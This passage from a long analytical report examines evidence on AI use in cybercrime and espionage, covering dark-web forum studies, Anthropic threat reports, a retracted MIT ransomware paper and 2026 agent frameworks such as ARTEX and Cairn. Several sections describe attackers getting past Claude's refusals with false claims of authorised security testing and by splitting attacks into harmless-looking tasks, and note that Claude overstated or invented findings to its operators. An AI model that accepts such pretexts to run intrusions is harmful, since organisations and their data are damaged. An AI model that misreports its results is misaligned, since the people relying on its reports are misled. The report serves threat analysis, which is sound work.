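Sundriyal and colleagues also looked for mentions of AI at each of the six stages of fraud they identified on Dread. They searched posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT". They counted each post or comment with at least one of these terms as one AI event. The table groups the nine communities by stage.

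| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | Fake documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
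| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI seems to come up less often in the stages where criminals take and launder the money, though the numbers are tiny. Those stages, execution and extraction, together had only 8 of the 1,102 AI events. This is partly because they had less than 5% of all the posts and comments, but at the forum's average rate of AI mentions they would still have had about 52 events. The hacking community raises that average a lot. Compared with the communities that discuss stolen data, AI came up about half as often in these two stages.

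The timing also fits. Members of the hacking community used AI-related terms as early as 2018, and the monthly rate at which they used them rose about 79-fold after ChatGPT came out. The first AI event in execution dates from May 2024, and the first in extraction from February 2025.

Sundriyal and colleagues offer three possible explanations: AI may be of limited use in these stages, it may just be arriving late, or people may avoid describing live operations on a semi-public forum. They can't tell from their data which of these is right. If AI does become useful for handling the money, they expect it to be used first in laundering, where each case is different and members already ask each other for a lot of advice.

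Counting words is also a crude way to measure use, because it counts a joke about ChatGPT as an event and misses a launderer who has an AI model write fake invoices but doesn't mention it.

The result is still informative because cashing out is one of the main bottlenecks for criminal businesses. If criminals had found a way for AI to relieve it, one would expect more than five mentions in eight years in the community devoted to laundering.

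### What forums can't show

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about invite-only groups, large criminal organisations, people who only talk in private or governments' hackers. Some criminals may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube.

Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that when something works in the criminal underground, people start selling it, along with guides and support. AI is fashionable, so a seller with an AI tool that really made hacking easier would have every reason to advertise it. The researchers looked for a market for such tools and didn't find one.

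This argument is strong for commodity cybercrime, which depends on tools being for sale, but much weaker for closed ransomware groups, which have no reason to share their tools. Both forum studies could also have missed some products that are for sale, because they found their material by searching for AI-related words. Those searches wouldn't match an advertisement for AI-written malware if the seller never mentioned AI.

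### A ransomware seller who couldn't code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who may fit that description. A seller based in the UK had been offering ransomware on several forums, including Dread, since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding malware from antivirus software $1,200. The seller had used Claude to develop the products and, as far as Anthropic could tell, could not have written the encryption or fixed problems without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), which announced the report, says the seller had "only basic coding skills".

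If Anthropic is right, the seller is a counterexample to the finding that AI does little for beginners. This doesn't extend to the buyers, who could already get ransomware, along with a leak site and other services, by joining an affiliate programme. Anthropic considers the malware capable but does not report any victims or how many copies the seller sold.

The seller's lack of skill is also uncertain, because Anthropic had to infer it from conversations with Claude. Someone who asks a model to write encryption code may be able to write it but prefer not to. In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking malware developer clearly knew a lot about the inner workings of Windows but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

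The report's best evidence that AI can stand in for skill comes from another kind of fraud, in which North Korean workers used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and sent their salaries to the regime. North Korea used to train such workers for years. The ones Anthropic found seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. Employers presumably checked some of the work they were paying for, so it must have been good enough.

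But 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, the kind of generic programming AI products are designed for. The case is therefore evidence against the forum finding that beginners gain little, but it supports the finding that AI helps mostly with ordinary coding.

### One extortionist, at least 17 targets

The other well-known case in the report is closer to the Stand-Alone Complex. One criminal used Claude Code in a data extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data but didn't encrypt anything.

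Claude Code worked on every stage of the campaign. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, and helped during live break-ins. When antivirus software caught one of the attacker's tools, Claude Code suggested ways to disguise the tool. It then sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial accounts to decide how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within two or three days. For some victims it drew up a "profit plan" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individual donors.

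Criminals can't easily rent the hands-on work of an attack. If an AI agent does most of that work, one person can attack many more victims, including some that weren't worth the effort before.

The case provides much less evidence about beginners. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the attacker had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly said in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* that a sophisticated individual could now do what might once have taken a team of such people.

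Anthropic goes further in its report, arguing that one can no longer infer an attacker's skill from the complexity of the attack. That may be true of the ransomware seller, but it doesn't follow from the extortion case, where the attacker seems to have known what to ask for.

Anthropic can see what people typed into its model, which forum researchers can't, so it has better evidence of what AI did in a particular crime. Forum research is better evidence of how common such crimes are. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and one attacker with 17 targets, even if real, is weak evidence of what thousands of other criminals are doing. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's logs, and Hughes and colleagues warn that companies with something to sell have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends.

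### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), gives a badly wrong estimate of how common AI use is in ransomware attacks. It examined 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them (80.83%) to criminals who used AI. Its summary simplified this to AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

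The data can't support this claim because the paper labelled eight ransomware groups as AI users and counted every incident by those groups, without checking whether each attack involved AI. Under this method, if one gang member had used ChatGPT to translate an email, all of the gang's attacks would count as AI attacks.

Even the labels had little evidence to support them. For four of the groups (LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta), the paper cited advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. None of the CISA advisories it cited mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). These four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents, or 75%.

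The source for Akira, which had another 314 incidents, was a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. That was a prediction for the year after the incidents in the data. Only FunkSec, with 74 incidents (2.6% of the total), had a cited source whose title described the group as AI-powered, and that title included the word "alleged". The paper also listed WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017 and spread without AI.

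The paper is dated April 2025, and its figure circulated for about six months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks and that the figure rested on comprehensive real-world data. This version omitted even the paper's looser wording, which referred to groups that use AI.

Security researchers began criticizing the paper in late October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont dismissed it as almost complete nonsense and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT then took the paper off its website and said a revised version was coming.

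Beaumont's own evidence was better. He pointed out that companies that investigate break-ins keep tracing them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of the network. This is good evidence that AI hadn't replaced the usual ways in, but weaker evidence that criminals weren't using AI, because an investigator who finds a stolen password usually can't tell whether an AI model helped sort through the data it came from.

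He also overstated the opposite case, writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Two months before the dispute, Anthropic had described someone in the UK who was selling such ransomware for $400.

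## What did the AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025 show?

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an AI agent did most of the hands-on work in a real espionage campaign, using familiar methods, while people approved the main steps. The details are hard to check because nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model the attackers used.

### State hackers with chatbots

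Government hackers had used language models before, but mainly to look things up, translate text and write small pieces of code. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes five groups that had used OpenAI's services, two from China and one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar, possibly for the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text, probably for phishing them. The Iranian group generated phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. One of the Chinese groups used the chatbot much like a search engine, and the chatbot refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious.

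Neither company had seen these groups use AI in a particularly novel attack. Microsoft thought attackers were treating AI as another productivity tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) adds that in earlier tests with outside experts, GPT-4 helped attackers do little that they couldn't already do with public non-AI tools. Both companies had a commercial reason to play down the threat, but the requests they listed do look mundane.

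In cases like these, a person had to read the answer and do something with it. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein describes how this changed during 2025. In March, attackers were copying and pasting from chatbots to build malware or phishing messages. Once Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group had Claude Code running the hacking tools itself.

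### How the attackers divided the work

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

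The attackers built a framework that connected Claude Code to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model operate other software. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. This deception got past Claude's safeguards for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

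Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude Code did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Very little | Chose the targets and convinced Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems at several targets at once and looked for weak points | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found and tested flaws, wrote exploit code and, once it had approval, used it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
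| Movement inside the network | Collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems and recorded what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records of the systems, passwords and methods | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

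In one break-in, Claude scanned the target and found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It looked up ways to exploit the flaw, wrote the code and confirmed that it worked. The operator then reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude used the exploit to get in and began looking around the internal network. Anthropic says such a sequence takes Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

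Claude had even more independence when handling stolen data. In another example, it logged in to a database with a stolen password, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the results by how useful they were. This took two to six hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to keep. Spies would otherwise have to do the slow work of sorting stolen files themselves, so the time saved may have mattered as much to them as the help with breaking in.

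### What people still had to decide

Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If "campaign" means the attack on a single target, people would have made at most 180 decisions for 30 targets. At 20 minutes each, the longest review time in Anthropic's examples, that is 60 hours, or less than two working weeks for one person. The real total was probably lower, since most attacks never reached the later phases. But the 60-hour figure doesn't include the time people spent building the framework and fixing things that went wrong.

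The reviews were partly to catch mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude was wrong, so it's unclear how much of the saved time the attackers spent checking its results.

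People also made choices that depended on what the group wanted, such as which organisations to attack and which data to keep. A more accurate model would need less checking, but a spy agency might still want to make these choices itself. The number of human approvals is therefore a poor measure of what the model could do alone.

### How many break-ins succeeded?

Anthropic says only that it confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four. CyberScoop's article begins with the incorrect statement that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches, when 30 was roughly the number of targets.

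SC Media estimates a success rate of 10–17%, and suggests that either the defences worked or the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. The rate could also be low because Anthropic banned the accounts before the attackers had finished. We don't know how often a human team would have succeeded against the same organisations, so the low rate is weak evidence that Claude was bad at the job. The successes still show that the framework worked outside a laboratory, and Anthropic says the confirmed victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

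### Where the 80–90% figure comes from

Anthropic says Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently, and estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the framework sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type instructions. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to an operator.

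This is good evidence of automation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its 80–90% figure is a share of requests, tasks or hours, and the choice could make a big difference. One network scan might produce hundreds of requests, while a person's decision to attack a government agency might count as one. In the two timed examples above, the operator's share of the time ranges from about 1% to 14%, so people presumably did more work elsewhere in the campaign.

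Anthropic was also less careful in its public summary than in its full report. The summary said AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign", without limiting this figure to tactical work. It also said Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The figure leaves out a lot of human work. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had to do it. As an illustration, if building it took as many hours as all the tactical work in the campaign, and Claude did 85% of the tactical work, Claude's share of the whole would be about 43%. But attackers can reuse a framework, and over ten campaigns of the same size, Claude's share would rise to about 77%.

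It is also unclear how much of the coordination Claude did. In one passage of Anthropic's report, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for other instances of itself. In another, the software around Claude tracks the attack, moves it from one phase to the next and combines the results. If that software was mostly ordinary code, some of what looks like Claude's autonomy was the work of the people who wrote the code.

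### The critics' case

Security researchers quickly complained that Anthropic had given them little they could check or use. Reports on new attacks normally include *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Anthropic published none and didn't name the hacking tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist who goes by djnn, who objected that very little in the report was verifiable and that it didn't tell defenders how to recognise an AI agent in their networks.

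A month earlier, the security company Volexity had been more open, publishing indicators for a group that it believed was using language models. It inferred this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions. Outsiders can check this kind of evidence more easily, but it can't show what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic had the conversations themselves, which makes its decision to publish so little of them more frustrating.

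Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that tools to detect them already existed. Anthropic's account is largely consistent with this. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for scanning networks, attacking databases and cracking passwords, and the code they wrote themselves mostly connected these tools to Claude. Anthropic and Beaumont disagree about whether connecting familiar tools in this way is an important change.

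Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out in CyberScoop that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done as well. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have been about as efficient. She doubts the 90% figure and sees the campaign as advanced automation under human direction, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. The possibility that standard tools might have done as well is the most important objection when judging how much AI helped the attackers, because Anthropic compared Claude with people working by hand, and state hackers had been automating parts of their work for years.

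Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so he wasn't a neutral observer either. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the campaign.

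The choice of Claude also puzzled people, including Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco. She would have expected Chinese state hackers to use a private model, since an American company was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. They may instead have found Claude better at the work, but no public evidence settles the question.

### Anthropic's replies and the MITRE listing

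Klein responded to the complaint about indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. This would help those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the report. Anthropic has since become somewhat more open. Its September 2026 threat report has a section for indicators in its account of a Russian espionage group.

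Klein also gave reasons for blaming China. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because attackers can fake them. The overlaps could be much stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published them. Klein said there was more that he couldn't disclose.

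The claim that such an attack was possible has better outside support. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work makes Anthropic's account more plausible, though it can't confirm what happened to the 30 organisations.

Supporters can also point to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. It says the group has a "likely China nexus" and matches the group's actions to about two dozen techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and using valid accounts. Anthropic's report had no such list, which was one of the gaps djnn complained about. But the entry isn't independent confirmation, because its data file, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's own report as the source.

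The same caution applies to Congress's response to the case. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more careful description than Anthropic's. Lawmakers evidently took the report seriously, but their request relied on Anthropic's findings.

MITRE's list partly supports Beaumont, because it shows that the individual actions fit into known categories. It is less useful for judging whether the campaign as a whole was new, because it records techniques such as network scanning and password theft but not whether a person or an AI agent chose their order. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100 because an agent had strung standard techniques together, and pointed out that ATT&CK had no entry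 for this kind of orchestration.

### New labour, old methods

The campaign was new in how much of the work Claude did and how fast. The state hackers in the 2024 reports asked a chatbot for help and then carried out the attacks themselves. GTG-1002's operators had Claude carry out the steps at several organisations at once, and spent minutes reviewing hours of its work. Klein estimates that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. Even if Claude did closer to 50% of the work than 90%, that would still be a large change from 2024.

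The methods were old. Claude looked for known types of flaw, used standard tools and moved through networks with stolen passwords. Anthropic doesn't report that Claude found a new class of vulnerability, and doesn't say whether the individual flaws were already public. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" and that the worrying part was how far AI had directed them.

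People who hold the acceleration view can fairly describe the campaign as existing espionage done with less labour. The group was already well resourced, people chose the targets, and the defences that work against human intruders were still relevant. The case also gives little support to Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run attacks like this, since skilled people had to build the framework first. That objection would be much weaker if someone else built a framework and gave it away. But people who hold the acceleration view can no longer treat AI as just a better search engine and coding assistant for state hackers.

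The campaign gives the novel-capability view good support on how much human labour an attack needs. Claude, working as an agent, found flaws in real organisations, wrote exploits for them and got into some valuable targets with only occasional human direction. Some of this supervision was needed because Claude made mistakes, and later models might make fewer. But the campaign doesn't show AI doing something that skilled attackers couldn't, and Anthropic says too little about the victims' defences to tell whether any was a hardened target.

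## What have attackers' AI agents done since then?

In 2026 attackers used AI agents against thousands of organisations and broke into some of them, mostly through old weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. The 2025 espionage group had to build its own software for coordinating agents, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download such software for free. There is less evidence that AI has given attackers anything they couldn't get before, and the best example is a zero-day that criminals may never have used.

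### A criminal zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believe an attacker developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser. Prominent cybercriminals had jointly planned to use it in a mass attack on the program's users.

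The script only worked for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals can meet this requirement by buying stolen passwords in bulk, but two-factor login is one of the main things that stops them from using those passwords. A way around it would have been most valuable to people who already had many passwords for the program.

The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic. A developer had built in an assumption about what to trust that contradicted the two-factor requirement. Google doesn't give the details, but suppose a program asks for a code from the user's phone unless a request carries a label marking that check as already done. An attacker who can add the label can skip the check.

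Automated tools are bad at finding such mistakes. Fuzzers feed a program unusual input and watch for crashes, and other tools scan the code for known dangerous patterns. But a logic flaw needn't cause a crash, and each line may look correct on its own. A language model can read the code, work out what the developer meant the login to do, and notice an exception that defeats it. Google Threat Intelligence Group adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies. A careful human reviewer could also find this kind of flaw, but a model can read the code faster.

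Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the script, which had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It also ruled out Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*.

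The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Someone could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the script. The flaw is a logic error, which is consistent with a model having found it, but people find logic errors too.

Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, and says this "may have" prevented the attack. There are no known victims, so the case mainly shows what criminals were preparing to do.

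Government hackers were also interested in using AI to find software flaws. Some experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that was meant to help the model read code like an expert. It was based on more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases that the Chinese platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks building such a large stock of exploits would have been impractical without AI. This is a good example of acceleration, since the flaws were already public.

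### Frameworks that anyone can download

Attackers who use ARTEX avoid most of the work of building a framework, which Anthropic's Jacob Klein had called the hardest part of the 2025 campaign. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against systems that companies overlook, such as supplier portals and old services.

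ARTEX's developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that we can't tell from this count how many belonged to criminals, since ARTEX is also a tool for testing one's own defences. A Japanese-led investigation looked for signs of attacks and found about 1,000 suspicious servers online since October, most of them hosting tools like ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*.

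The attackers who used ARTEX had little in common. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, the espionage group VAPOR PANDA, and a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted three South Korean banks. That attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

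The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. The named cases are weak evidence for this, because two of them involve state-linked groups that presumably already had skilled staff. The cases are better evidence that ARTEX saves skilled attackers time.

### Can a beginner do it?

One beginner's attacks are well documented. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which he ran on a server he had hacked. The server's owner, who knew people at the malware research group OALABS, found the hacker's working folder and gave it to the group, with logs of more than 1,000 AI sessions.

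His prompts were vague and full of typos. He would paste in a list of addresses and write "recon this". Claude then found which services were reachable, looked up published flaws, wrote exploits, copied out data and produced a report on each victim. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but he got past the objections by claiming he was doing an authorised security test. He had used the same copy of Claude to improve his CV, which contained his real name.

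The OALABS logs include the prompts and the commands that the models ran, so we can see what the attacker did and what the models did. Anthropic had to guess how skilled its example, a British ransomware seller, was. The OALABS case is therefore a much better counterexample to the finding that AI does little for beginners.

But there is no evidence that the man earned anything. He asked Claude to rank his victims by how much ransom they might pay. He also got into a machine linked to a Bitcoin wallet holding roughly $4 million, but the file with the keys was encrypted. He used AI to break in, then got stuck on turning that access into money, which is one of the bottlenecks in ordinary cybercrime.

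Incident responders at the security company Arete, however, concluded from a campaign against FortiGate firewalls that AI can make attackers more efficient at scale but doesn't replace technical skill (*Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*). The beginner's success contradicts this less than it seems to. His agents relied on published flaws, so his results are weak evidence of how he would have done against a company that had installed its updates.

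### How much people still did

TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, analysed three servers that attackers had used against Japanese organisations and left exposed. The attackers had delegated very different amounts of work to AI.

In the first case, someone used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, to divide an attack among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the agents covered every stage from reconnaissance to data theft and could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, they checked at least 19 organisations for exploitable flaws and wrote a report on each in the same format.

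TrendAI confirmed serious compromises at only some of the targets and found no evidence of success at many of the others, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). The identical reports suggest that the platform did the routine work, but they aren't evidence of how skilled its operator was.

In the second case, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan it and build tools more quickly. The campaign lasted 24 days. One break-in was through a mapping server that still had its default password, and the attacker stole property records, Windows passwords and emails.

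The third operator was experienced and used AI only to write tools and scripts. According to Mynavi News, TrendAI inferred even this limited use from how the scripts looked. The operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October, so a skilled attacker could still do a lot without handing the attack over to agents.

Google's security business Mandiant investigated a faster operation in the second quarter of 2026. A criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for its agents. In under six hours, the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

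The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors and switched internet addresses without help. Their traffic came from the victim's own cloud, which made it look more legitimate. The person made the first break-in, according to Google's account, and supplied the instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes these instructions as ready-made playbooks. A beginner could have copied them from an expert, so the speed of the attack is poor evidence of the attacker's skill.

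### A break-in for $50

The clearest case of delegation involves Cairn, an open-source AI problem-solving platform. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed Cairn installations that hackers were using, and watched them work. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes the most prolific of these hackers, a Chinese speaker whose instructions were fewer than 100 characters long. From 25 September the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

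A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimates that the AI usage cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 per success. That is about $4 per attempt, so the hacker could afford to fail 11 times out of 12.

In the worked example of an extortion attack, the assumed price of access to a company's network was $2,000. The $50 figure isn't directly comparable, because hacking a company's website may not give access to its network. The appliance company SharkNinja said its hacked site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information, and Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters, which identified the victims, couldn't establish how much the hacker stole.

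Some of the agents' work went beyond trying default passwords. After finding no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel with a subtle flaw in how it processed data. They reported exploiting it after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, was impressed. People who hold the novel-capability view expect this sort of persistence from agents. A skilled person could have found the same route, but probably wouldn't have spent that long on one of 1,200 websites.

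### How often do the agents get in?

The table compares three campaigns with figures for both attempts and successes. The percentages are approximate because most of the figures are minimums.

| Targets | Tried | Broken into | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company websites attacked through Cairn | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 customers attacked with ARTEX | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | 7% |
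| Swiss organisations | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The second row comes from an October attack on ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service. Storm-0940 used compromised application identities to try to sign in to the service's customers' Microsoft 365 systems. IBTimes UK reports more than 2,250 attempted sign-ins, though The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* mistakenly says the attack gave access to that many systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers.

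Switzerland's figures look much worse for defenders. In late November the head of its cybersecurity agency, Florian Schütz, confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of them targeted critical infrastructure operators, and that two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The agency hasn't named the victims, and nobody has established who the attackers were or how skilled they were. The agency described agents that scan for known flaws, run many attacks in parallel and change methods when defenders respond. It named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of such tools.

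Four out of five is not a success rate, however, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company that has lost control of its systems has more reason to call the government than one whose firewall blocked an attack. In its first notice, the agency said that the agents had succeeded in every case then known, and it hasn't explained why the count changed. The other two rows are each based on a list of attempts, so they give a better idea of how often agents fail.

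Attack counts also depend on what each source includes. CrowdStrike counts nine confirmed VAPOR PANDA cases, but only those that went beyond the initial break-in. The Vanguard USA attributes about 140 breaches in 11 days to the group. Both figures could be right if most of the break-ins went no further.

Attackers' own records can also be wrong, because agents can report successes they didn't have, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Amazon captured records from ARTEX agents on decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November, but couldn't verify what the agents reported doing elsewhere.

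### Old weaknesses and a new thing to steal

Most of these attacks used familiar methods. TrendAI says that AI has given attackers a bigger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, just after the period covered by its annual review. The Hacker News reports that the attackers exploited passwords left in code repositories, missing authentication and similar weaknesses. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are mostly going after known problems, but faster and at larger scale.

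Google also found in its November report that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). This is a serious weakness against a hardened target with people watching the network, but it hardly matters on a forgotten website. Google expects the tools to become stealthier. It had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack pipeline in September, but it reported one in November, the patch-comparing program exploit_agent.

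Attackers now steal access to AI itself. In the largest campaign that Amazon's decoys recorded, agents searched for customers' keys to paid AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to run more searches. Mandiant has dealt with several thefts of this kind, and Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

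Google named the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers to attackers' use of AI. A campaign that uses stolen keys to cover its AI costs could therefore grow much faster than one that doesn't, though its methods are still those of ordinary password theft.

### What 289 reported incidents can show

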